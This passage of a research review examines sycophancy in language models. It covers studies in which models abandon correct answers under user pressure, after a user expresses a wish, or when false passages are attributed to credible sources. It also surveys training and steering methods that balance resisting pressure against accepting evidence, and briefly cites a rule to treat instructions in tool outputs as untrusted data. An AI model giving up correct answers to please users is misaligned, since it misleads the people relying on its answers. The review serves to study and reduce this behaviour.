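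If a model defers to users mainly to gain approval, a developer could reduce that deference without changing how the model uses documents. But if the same habit makes it defer to both users and documents, making it firmer with users may also make it ignore good Wikipedia articles.

### Changing who makes the claim

Shapira and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They used questions that a model had answered correctly from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong answer that another model rated most plausible. The sentence attributed this answer to the user, an unnamed acquaintance, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

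The models followed wrong claims from every kind of source, and they followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the sentence gave a higher figure for its past accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%). One version cited "a carefully fact-checked encyclopedia entry", but Shapira and colleagues grouped it with textbooks and other references, so the effect of an encyclopedia alone is unclear.

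An answer from a lookup tool was among the most persuasive. Most models shifted their answers nearly as much when the user reported what the tool had returned. The models apparently responded more to an answer being presented as a lookup result than to whether it came directly from the tool or through the user, although a user's report is easier to invent.

In another test, Shapira and colleagues gave models prompts with two wrong answers, one from the user and one from another source. They swapped the answers in a second version so that neither side always had the more tempting one. When models changed their answer, they sided more often with the source that the prompt presented as more trustworthy. If they had mainly been trying to agree with the user, they should have sided with the user more often.

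### Changing who sees the answer

A model might believe its first answer and still give the user the answer they want to hear. To test for this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the reply and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

The models had understood the instructions. They answered questions about who would read the reply. In a separate task, they chose between a fixed number of points and a larger number awarded only if the user saw the response, and they used the information about the audience when it affected their points.

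This is good evidence against the idea that models deliberately flatter whoever is watching, but weaker evidence against the idea that preference training taught them to agree, because a trained habit need not depend on the audience. Both prompts also specified that only correctness would affect the score, so there was no stated reward for pleasing the user.

### What the gap between Opus and Sonnet implies

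Models that follow users less also tend to follow credible sources less. In a comparison that included helpful suggestions, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%. Sonnet 5's rates were 78% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates.

Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct and followed a wrong first answer; the other half were wrong and followed a right one. A model that accepted every correct suggestion and no wrong ones would have an acceptance rate of 50%. If the two halves count equally, Opus's 27% means that it accepted at most 54% of the correct suggestions from credible sources, and Sonnet's 98% means that it accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones.

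Being less sycophantic does not by itself make Opus the better model. By Bayes' rule, a model should usually accept a textbook's answer unless it is nearly certain of its own, so Sonnet's 98% for textbooks may be closer to the ideal. Its 78% for users is harder to defend, since it implies that Sonnet accepted at least 56% of users' wrong suggestions after first answering correctly. Sonnet did distinguish more between textbooks and users, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 6 for Opus. To judge which model updates better, we would need to know each model's confidence and its separate rates for right and wrong suggestions.

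### Does the user get extra weight?

Models seem to give a claim extra weight when it comes from the user. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim from the user more often than the same claim from an acquaintance. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured this difference directly in *BASIL*. They asked six models for the probability of an outcome given some evidence. They then repeated the question twice, first adding that a named stranger believed the outcome would occur, then attributing that belief to the user ("I believe").

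All six models moved further towards the user's belief than towards a stranger's. The extra shift would raise a 50% estimate to 52% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 76% in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. In GPT-4o mini, a stranger's belief moved a 50% estimate to 58%, and the user's belief moved it only about 2 points further. So most of what looks like sycophancy in that model would have occurred whoever held the belief.

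The tasks involved predicting how conversations would end and making judgments about morals and customs, so the effects may be larger or smaller on factual questions. Giving extra weight to the user's view can also be reasonable, because the user may know more about the situation than a stranger does.

A user's wish is a clearer test of whether a model is being sycophantic or updating on evidence, because wanting an answer to be true is no evidence that it is. Shapira and colleagues included sentences such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by an option. On questions about science and common sense, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 73.6% of its right answers after the user expressed a wish, compared with 51.3% after ordinary statements of belief or doubt. Llama-3.1-8B gave up about 58% after wishes and 57% after ordinary statements. A model that weighed only evidence would have given wishes far less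 weight than beliefs. At least for these two small models, the result fits approval-seeking better than it fits Shapira and colleagues' own account.

### Removing 1,000 weights

To find out whether deference to users and to sources depends on the same parts of a model, Shapira and colleagues set some weights to zero. They collected 512 cases for each of the two small models in which it had given in to a user. For each weight w, they estimated how much its removal would increase the model's loss ℓ on those replies, which is a measure of how unlikely the model finds them:

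change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive score means removing the weight should make giving in less likely. The researchers protected weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then removed the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest scores, about one weight in ten million.

On new questions with the same kinds of user statement, Llama changed 37.5% of its right answers, down from 57.4%, and Qwen changed 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 similar weights at random had almost no effect. Scores on most general tests stayed close to the originals.

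The removal also weakened the models' response to sources described as reliable, although none appeared in the examples used to choose the weights. The table gives the average shift in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) in the direction the claim encouraged.

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
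| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Reliable source doubts the model's wrong answer | 1.84 | 1.57 | 17.20 | 11.29 |

The same operation reduced useful updating more than sycophancy in Llama, but did the opposite in Qwen. In Llama, the effect of a reliable correction fell by 53% and the effect of a user's wrong claim fell by 35%. In Qwen, these effects fell by 25% and 42%.

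The researchers also chose 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. In Qwen, 30% of these matched the weights chosen from user claims, and in Llama 39% did. When the researchers repeated the user-based selection with different examples, the overlap was 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, so the overlap between source and user claims was a little under half of what a perfect match would be expected to show. Weights chosen for recalling facts without any claim overlapped by only about 1%.

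The behaviours therefore share some weights, but those weights may not be used to evaluate evidence. Some of them could just make a model more likely to repeat an option that the prompt mentions. Llama's results hint at this, since its response to a reliable source fell by half when the source named a new answer but by only 15% when the source just cast doubt on the old one. In Qwen, the response to a source that cast doubt on the old answer fell by 34%, so repetition is a weaker explanation there.

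Removing the weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise of users' work or agreement with their moral views. The term "sycophancy" probably covers several behaviours with different causes.

### When in training does deference appear?

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families. These included base models, which have learned only to predict text, and models from later stages of post-training, such as supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example conversations, and preference optimisation, where it learns from comparisons between replies.

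Yao and colleagues measured the *lead*, which is the log-odds of the model's answer against the answer a claim names, and the *push*, which is how much the claim reduces the lead. The model switches to the named answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Under Bayes' rule, a source of a given reliability should reduce the lead by a fixed amount, which is 2.2 for a source that is right 90% of the time.

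The models behaved roughly this way when a claim came before the question. Across questions, the push varied by a factor of two or three at most, while the lead varied much more. Base models already responded more to a professor than to a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each model family on four sets of questions, and in 196 of 200 cases the difference went in the same direction in the base model and its final version. Deference to a claim in the prompt and the ranking of sources therefore come mainly from learning to predict text.

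Some of the push was not a response to evidence. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about which option is correct, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. Compared with that sentence, a professor's or a user's opinion added about 1 to the push in base models and 2 to 4 in the final versions of three families. By the formula, adding 1 is appropriate if the source is right 73% of the time, and adding 2 to 4 is appropriate if it is right 88 to 98% of the time. That higher accuracy may be realistic for a professor, but it is a generous estimate for an unknown user.

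Post-training also made the lead about 2 to 20 times larger but changed accuracy little on most of the questions. The final versions typically gave their chosen answer a probability of at least 0.89, although they answered only 57 to 71% of the MMLU questions correctly. A firmer model follows false claims less often, but it is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

### Giving in after an objection

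The pattern was different when the model had already answered and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yao and colleagues sorted the questions that each model got right into five groups by the size of its lead. Base models gave up at most 20% of their answers in almost every group, and close to none in the group with the largest leads. Every post-trained version gave up more than its base model in every group. The final versions gave up more than half of their least certain answers and between 6 and 52% of their most certain ones.

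When the user named another answer, being certain did even less to stop most models from switching. "I think the answer is B" changed 12 to 52% of right answers when it came before the question, but 61 to 100% when it came after the model's reply. The OLMo-2 assistants gave up all of their most certain answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a response to evidence would depend on how sure the model was. Qwen2.5's final version was an exception. It changed nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones.

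The tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference optimisation then reduced it in the Tülu-3 family, but in OLMo-2 it grew at each training stage. This complicates the theory that sycophancy comes from optimising for approval ratings. Example conversations in which an assistant apologises and changes its answer could teach the same habit, although people or models may have written those examples to win approval.

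The evidence on base models is limited. The conversation test could include only three, because OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter. One of them, Llama-3.1, gave up about half its answers at every level of certainty when the user named an alternative. The main tests also used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that replied with a single letter, so frontier models that reason before answering may behave differently.

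### Do the two studies conflict?

Shapira and colleagues tested only finished assistants, so their results show how deference works in those models but not which stage of training produced it. Yao and colleagues traced the origin of deference but did not look for shared weights. Both studies found that models treat a claim in the prompt as evidence and give more weight to more credible sources.

Shapira and colleagues and Yao and colleagues differ over why models give in to a user's objection. Shapira and colleagues treat it as another case of updating on context, and removing the 1,000 weights they identified reduced it. When the objection came after Llama's answer, the model gave up 48.6% of its right answers, down from 84.7%. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that post-training adds this behaviour. Both can be true, because behaviour learned in post-training can use parts of the model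 that formed earlier. But a general tendency to update cannot be the whole explanation if base models have that tendency and still largely ignore a bare objection.

Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so a direct test is possible. Researchers could use claims placed before a question to select one set of weights and objections made after an answer to select another, then remove each set in turn. If removing the second set made a model keep its answers but didn't change how it used documents, compliance in conversation would be a separate fault from deference to documents.

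In a two-stage test, the Wikipedia passage comes after the model's answer, as an objection would, but it also supplies evidence. The wording of the message may determine whether the model responds to it as an objection or as evidence, and "New source disagrees" is closer to an objection than a plain reference note is. Experimenters can check by comparing how often the model gives up confident and doubtful answers after reading the same kind of passage. If the rates are equal, the model is probably complying rather than weighing the evidence.

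### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published documents on how their models should behave cover instructions inside a document more fully than facts that contradict the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, classes search results and shared documents as "conversational inputs" that Claude should evaluate with good judgment. Claude may trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". Like the Bayesian standard, this guidance makes trust depend on reliability, but it does not specify how sure Claude must be before it overrules a good source.

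Believing an encyclopedia too readily is a different failing from sycophancy. The constitution discusses sycophancy in a separate passage about users' wellbeing, where it warns against flattery and unhealthy reliance.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose core, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, is a "chain of command" for deciding whose instructions apply. The first version, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to assume that quoted text, files and tool outputs contain "untrusted data", and to treat any instructions in them as information. That rule protects against hidden commands but doesn't require a model to doubt a date in an article. The rules thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* include "Don't be sycophantic" and a guideline on expressing uncertainty. Together, these two suggest that when a model can't settle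 a disagreement between its memory and a passage, it should report the disagreement instead of silently choosing one.

### When "sycophancy to context" is an apt name

Most definitions of sycophancy involve a person. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a model as sycophantic only if a user expresses a belief or preference, the model moves towards it, and the quality of the model's reasoning suffers. Sharma and colleagues' definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes as popular, also refers to the user's beliefs. Changing one's mind is not enough to count as sycophancy. In *Pander Score* (2026), Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out that a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic.

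By these definitions, the model that switched from Tchaikovsky to Max Bruch was not sycophantic, because the user had expressed no view and the note was better evidence than the model's uncertain recall. The term is also a poor fit for the models that accepted "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" from an unnamed source. They had no one to please, but they gave an unsupported claim too much weight if they took the question to be about the real world. "Overtrust" describes that error without implying a motive.

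"Sycophancy to context" fits when a passage gains influence because the user seems to favour it, without being better supported. An experimenter could test for this by presenting the same paragraph as a search result, as text the user pasted without comment, and as text the user pasted with the words "I'm hoping this is right". If the last version changed more answers than the other two, the extra changes would be sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found that a tool's answer was nearly as persuasive when the user reported it, which suggests that passing on a document adds little to its influence. Qwen's response to users' wishes suggests that expressing hope could add a lot.

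## Can a model resist pressure and still accept evidence?

Training can make a model better at resisting pressure without making it worse at using a Wikipedia note, but current methods do not do this reliably. In the most direct study, the same kind of training improved both behaviours on PopQA but made one of them much worse on another dataset. Other methods help a model choose between its memory and a passage, mainly when it already knows the answer.

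### How often pressure works before any extra training

Ma and colleagues pressured the four models whose correction rates are given above. After a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" The table shows how many right answers each model then changed to wrong ones. AQuA, the fourth dataset, consists of multiple-choice mathematics problems.

| Model | PopQA | TruthfulQA | EX-FEVER | AQuA | Average |
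|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.5% | 51.6% | 96.8% | 91.4% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 43.7% | 91.2% | 87.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.2% | 36.1% | 96.4% | 20.0% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.1% | 22.6% | 35.9% | 3.9% | 17.1% |

A model can resist pressure and still accept evidence, as Qwen3-8B did on PopQA. It gave up only 6.1% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 59% of its wrong ones after reading the Wikipedia note, almost as many as the other models. It did not do both on TruthfulQA, where it corrected only 7% of its wrong answers.

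The models also gave the evidence in a note less weight when the user presented it as a personal opinion. Average correction rates fell by 7 to 15 percentage points when "I think" replaced "Here is a reference note". This happened even though a user's unsupported claim could overturn most of a model's right answers.

### Training for one behaviour or both

Ma and colleagues then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, using pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt. They trained one version to keep right answers under pressure, one to correct wrong answers after reading evidence, and one on both sets of pairs. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. "Lost" means right answers given up under pressure, and "corrected" means wrong answers corrected after a reference note.

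| Dataset | Resist pressure: lost | Resist pressure: corrected | Accept evidence: lost | Accept evidence: corrected | Both: lost | Both: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −26.4 | +11.5 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | +20.7 | +7.8 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | +4.2 | −12.5 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.7 | +15.0 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

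The trade-off is clearest on EX-FEVER. Training Llama to resist pressure lowered the rate at which it gave up right answers by 32.9 points, but it also lowered the rate at which it corrected wrong ones by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 points when the user presented the note as an opinion. Part of the drop in corrections may not reflect worse reasoning, because with only two possible answers, a model can correct a mistake just by switching after any second message. Training it to stop doing so would lower both rates, even if it read the notes as well as before.

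Training to resist pressure did much less to reduce corrections on PopQA, where a correction requires finding a particular name or fact. It raised the correction rate by 9.6 points in Llama-3.1 and 5.0 in Llama-3.2, and lowered it by 3.4 in Gemma. PopQA is also the dataset closest to showing a model a Wikipedia article, so the evidence for a severe trade-off is weakest in the case most relevant to this report.

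Across all models and datasets, training to resist pressure worked in 12 of 16 cases. Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in nine of those 12, including any decline in the other behaviour, however small. In one of the nine, Llama-3.2 on PopQA, the correction rate rose with the reference note and fell by 1.2 points with the user's version.

### Why training on both helps only in part

Training on both kinds of pairs restored most of what Llama-3.1 had lost on EX-FEVER, but Llama-3.2's correction rate on that dataset still fell by 24.3 points. Qwen3 became more likely to give in to pressure on three datasets. Even training Qwen3 only to resist pressure had increased the share of right answers it gave up on every dataset, by 4.5 to 17.4 points.

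The choice of training examples may partly explain the trade-off. The number of resist-pressure pairs for each model is within three of the number of right answers it had kept under pressure, so the preferred replies probably came from cases where it had already resisted. By that calculation, Llama-3.1 had only about 55 such examples from EX-FEVER, while Qwen3 had about 1,000 in total, which mostly showed it what it already did. The combined set for Llama-3.1 had 875 pairs for accepting evidence and only 336 for resisting pressure. A better balance might reduce the trade-off, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

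The researchers' explanation is that yielding to pressure and accepting evidence use the same parts of the model. They scored each neuron and attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) by how much its response to the second message shifted the odds between a right and a wrong answer. On PopQA, depending on the model, 38 to 74% of the 50 highest-scoring neurons for yielding to pressure were also among the 50 highest for accepting evidence, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. On TruthfulQA, the top-50 lists of attention heads for the two behaviours had 26 to 35 heads in common.

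They also calculated the average change in activations that each kind of message caused. The two changes pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.84, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones. Shifting a model's activations along one of these directions should therefore tend to change both behaviours.

These measurements may exaggerate how much the behaviours have in common. Both compare a conversation with a second message to one without, so both would include the model's general reaction to any second message. Using a neutral second message that repeats the question as the comparison would remove that shared part. Shapira and colleagues found stronger evidence of overlap when they removed 1,000 weights, because this weakened responses to both users and reliable sources.

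### Separating the two directions

If the directions overlap, an experimenter can remove the overlap before using them. For a yielding direction v and an evidence direction u, Ma and colleagues calculated

v′ = v − [(v · u) ÷ (u · u)] × u

This leaves the part of v that is at right angles to u. They made the matching change to u, then added or subtracted multiples of the new directions while the model was scoring answers to TruthfulQA questions. They called a setting selective if it raised the correction rate for both versions of the note without increasing yielding. Removing the overlap raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36.

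The gains were small. The steering test had about 120 questions, and the reported percentages are consistent with some selective settings correcting only one more question. Qwen3's best setting did not reduce yielding, and Gemma's best result used the original, overlapping directions. With so many settings and so few questions, some settings would probably look selective by chance.

Ma and colleagues never showed a false passage to a model that had answered correctly. Even the version that improved both behaviours on PopQA might therefore have made Llama-3.1 easier to mislead with a false article.

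### Debating whether to trust the passage

Other researchers have tried to decide between memory and a passage, including when the passage is false. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, combine the model's confidence with a debate about the passage. Their method, SR-DCR, has three steps:

1. The model answers without the passage. The method treats its confidence as high if the probability score for that answer is at least 0.90. For Claude models, which do not provide these probabilities, it uses agreement among repeated answers.
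2. One copy of the model reads the passage and defends its answer. Another copy, which can't see the passage, argues for the answer from memory. A third copy reads the debate and judges whether the passage is reasonable.
3. If the judge accepts the passage, the method uses its answer. If the judge rejects it and the model was confident, the method uses the answer from memory. Otherwise it gives no answer.

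The researchers tested SR-DCR on 600 ClashEval questions, half with true passages and half with altered ones. The ordinary prompt contained the passage and four worked examples.

| Model | Altered passage: ordinary prompt | Altered passage: SR-DCR | True passage: ordinary prompt | True passage: SR-DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16.3% | 49.9% | 99.7% | 95.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.0% | 29.7% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
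| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.7% | 28.4% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 54.5% | 99.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43.0% | 47.9% | 98.7% | 91.0% |

SR-DCR always raised accuracy on altered passages and lowered it somewhat on true ones, so whether it helps overall depends on how many passages are false. By these figures, it would make Haiku more accurate if more than about 11% of passages were false. The threshold is 28% for GPT-4o and 61% for Sonnet. If passages are mostly right, as Wikipedia articles probably are, SR-DCR would make the two stronger models less accurate.

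The gains are also slightly overstated. SR-DCR's percentages do not fit the full 60 questions at each level of alteration, so Zhou and colleagues probably left out questions it did not answer. Counting those as wrong would lower Haiku's 49.9% to about 47%. That is still close to the 48% Haiku scored on the altered set from memory alone, so there was little room for improvement.

Longer debates made the judge more willing to accept passages, especially true ones. In a simpler version without the confidence check, GPT-4o's accuracy on true passages rose from 70% after one round to 96% after five, while its accuracy on altered passages fell from 57.3% to 45.3%. With equal numbers of true and altered passages, its overall accuracy rose from 63.7% to 70.7%, and overall accuracy also rose for the other four models.

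### Giving the model signals about the conflict

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TCR, a method that gives the model three numbers along with the passage. One measures how closely the passage matches the question's topic, another is meant to measure factual consistency, and the third estimates whether the model can answer from memory. A small trained component turns these numbers into extra input for the model, whose own weights stay the same. TCR adds only 0.3% more parameters.

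The reported gains are hard to interpret. According to the abstract, TCR reduced cases in which a misleading passage overrode the model's knowledge by 29.3 percentage points. But for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA questions, the measure of these overrides rises from 19.5 to 61.9, although the paper defines lower values as better. If Ye and colleagues accidentally reversed the label, this would be an improvement of 42.4 points, which doesn't match the abstract either.

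Another problem with the consistency score is that its formula compares the passage with the question, which usually states no answer for the passage to contradict. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) later found no benefit from TCR. They ran it on Llama-3.1-8B and scored each right answer +1, each wrong answer −1 and each refusal 0. Per 100 questions, TCR scored 17.0 and an ordinary prompt with the same information scored 27.5.

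### Training a model to fall back on memory

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, has produced larger gains. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), by Lin, Wen and colleagues, introduced a method called Knowledgeable-R1. The model answers each training question several times without the passage and several times with it. The method then calculates how likely the model would be, with the passage in the prompt, to give the answers it produced without the passage.

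Next, the method compares the two groups of answers. If the answers from memory are right and those based on the passage are wrong, training makes the answers from memory more likely when the passage is present. If the passage produced better answers, training favours those. The method also reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory, so that the model does not learn to ignore its memory altogether.

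The table compares Qwen2.5-7B after this training with the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning, which used only answers given with the passage. Both rows use questions from ConFiQA, which includes true and false passages. The columns divide the questions by whether the original model could answer them from memory.

| Questions | Memory right, passage wrong: ordinary | Memory right, passage wrong: Knowledgeable-R1 | Memory wrong, passage right: ordinary | Memory wrong, passage right: Knowledgeable-R1 |
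|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several conflicting facts | 46.5% | 79.6% | 72.2% | 69.1% |
| Single fact | 62.5% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 73.1% |

For questions with several conflicting facts, the share of right answers the model kept rose by 33 points, while the share of wrong answers it corrected fell by only 3 points. On single facts, which are closer to PopQA, both rates rose slightly. The gain over the untrained model was much larger. When shown false passages, the untrained model correctly answered only 19.8% of the several-fact questions and 28.5% of the single-fact questions, although it could otherwise answer them.

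Some of this improvement must have come from better reasoning, answer formatting or knowledge of the facts, rather than from choosing better between sources. On another type of ConFiQA question, which required several reasoning steps, the trained model answered 43.9% correctly with false passages, while the original model answered 25.9% correctly from memory. The false passages in training and testing also came from the same benchmark, so the model may have learned to recognise how the benchmark's makers altered them. A test with mistakes from real Wikipedia articles would show whether the skill transfers.

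*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that trains a model on debates. A weaker model proposes answers, a stronger one criticises them and a third judges the result. The weaker model then learns to give the right answers and avoid the wrong ones, including those that replaced a right answer during the debate. The researchers report that the trained model resists misleading passages better, without needing further debate.

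Huang and colleagues also noticed that such training could cut answers short, producing replies such as "Fort Dear". Such a reply could count as a harmful revision in a two-stage test even though the model had chosen the right source. They added a penalty for stopping before the end of an answer.

### Why no fixed preference is enough

Researchers can also make a model rely more on its memory or more on a passage, but they have to choose which, because the method doesn't identify the correct source. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, subtracted a model's average activations on questions with conflicting passages from its activations on the questions alone. When they added the resulting direction, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that came from memory rose from 33.7% to 56.8%. When they subtracted it, the share that came from the passage rose from 49.4%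 to 55.5%.

Pham Van and Tran show that any fixed choice will sometimes be poor, because a method's average score depends on how many of its passages are right. For example, a method that scores +70 on right passages and −60 on wrong ones averages +44 when 80% of passages are right and −34 when 20% are. A method that ignores passages and scores about 0 would do worse in the first setting and better in the second. To do well in both, a system needs some idea of how often its passages are right.

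When a passage strongly changes a model's prediction, the passage and the model's memory disagree, but the size of the change doesn't show which one is wrong. One existing method gives the passage more influence when the disagreement is larger. When the prompt contained wrong information on questions Llama could answer from memory, Llama answered 69.7% of them incorrectly with this method, compared with 19.9% with an ordinary prompt.

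Pham Van and Tran tested their alternative on GRACE, a benchmark built from Wikidata facts. Each question is paired with right facts, missing facts, wrong facts, or both right and wrong facts, so differences in results can't come from different questions. Their system prompts the model six times for relevant facts it knows and gives more weight to facts that recur. The model then reads these facts along with the supplied ones and identifies what each source supports. A trained program chooses an answer or declines to give one.

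The user can tell this program the share π of cases in which the supplied information is right. The program learned from data in which that share was 25%, and it adjusts the odds of an answer from the supplied information by

new odds = old odds × [π ÷ (1 − π)] ÷ [0.25 ÷ 0.75]

If the system originally assigns such an answer a 40% chance of being right and the user sets π to 75%, the odds rise from 2:3 to 6:1. That is a probability of 86%, so the system would normally give that answer.

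Asking the model for its knowledge first greatly improved accuracy when the supplied facts were wrong but the model knew the answer. Qwen3.5-35B rose from 8.2% correct with an ordinary prompt to 67.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 12.0% to 32.2%. The full system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods.

The method was less successful elsewhere. On ClashEval, it scored −29.1 with Llama, meaning it gave more wrong answers than right ones. A method that ignored the document did better, at −9.5, partly because 89% of the documents were altered. On questions about housing law, where the model knew little, the method scored 2.0 with Qwen, while an ordinary prompt scored 11.4. Pham Van and Tran acknowledge that their method helps little when the model does not know the answer.

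### The limit on filtering revisions

One possible safeguard is to let the model revise its answer, then block harmful revisions. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, points out that a revision can turn a right answer into a wrong one only if the first answer was right. A filter that caught every harmful revision would therefore have to distinguish changed answers that were originally right from those that were originally wrong. Its accuracy is limited by the information available for making that distinction.

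Hu tested this by having models answer multiple-choice questions and then telling them that other models disagreed. The best signals of whether the first answer was right, such as confidence or activations, scored 0.64 to 0.89. This score is the chance that a signal ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A confidence filter that blocked about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the useful ones. Hu counts any change from a wrong answer as useful, even a change to another wrong answer, so some of the blocked "useful" revisions would not have corrected the answer.

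At moderate strengths, changing a model's activations did not make it better at avoiding harmful revisions while still making useful ones. When Hu shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a direction associated with being right, the rates of harmful and useful revisions changed by amounts within 1 percentage point of each other. At a much higher strength, however, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful revisions fell by about 62 points, while its rate of useful revisions fell by 30.

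Hu rejects that setting because it prevents too many useful revisions. But the accuracy formula used earlier implies that it could still raise final accuracy if more than about a third of first answers were right and such strong steering did no other damage.

Even with this limit, Ma and colleagues' trade-off may be avoidable. To ignore a bare "Are you sure?" and still use a reference note, a model has to recognise which message contains evidence, but it does not have to know whether its first answer was right. Qwen3-8B's original results on PopQA suggest that a model can do this.

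Knowing whether the first answer was right matters more when a true and a false article look equally convincing. Even then, a passage gives the model more information than it had in Hu's tests, where the other models supplied no reasons or evidence. It may contain a detail that confirms the first answer, or an absurd value that suggests the passage is wrong. Hu leaves tests with retrieved documents for later work, but recommends adding such information before a model revises its answer.

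### Simpler remedies

Hiding the model's first answer is the best-tested simple remedy, but it doesn't work reliably. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, it removed the extra confidence that came from seeing the answer but left the overreaction to disagreement. With Wikipedia passages, Kashani Motlagh and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate when the prompt left out its first answer, although the instructions also differed. According to the accuracy formula, hiding the answer should help most when first answers are usually wrong and passages are usually right, but this still needs a direct test.

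Asking the model to compare reasons has had mixed results. In the closest test in Zhou and colleagues' study, a model answered with the passage in view, criticised its answer and then revised it. On altered passages, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 9.7% to 25.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 42.3% to 22.3%. Both models also became less accurate on true passages. The model could still see the passage when it wrote its criticism, so it may have checked its answer against false text.

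Hu also found that a program trained on models' written reasons for changing an answer could not tell harmful changes from useful ones, with a score of 0.46. It may be better to ask for reasons before showing the passage, as Pham Van and Tran did with their notes. A two-stage test could ask for supporting facts along with the first answer, then ask the model to compare those facts with the Wikipedia article. This design follows from Pham Van and Tran's results, but their experiment also used repeated answers and a trained program, so it doesn't show how well a prompt alone would work.

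Telling a model how reliable the source is works for some models and not others, as Ravikiran and Vohra found with Gemma and GPT-5.4. Pham Van and Tran avoided this problem by giving the reliability estimate to a separate program that adjusts the odds directly. Both approaches need an accurate estimate for the particular passages, including how often the search returns the wrong article.
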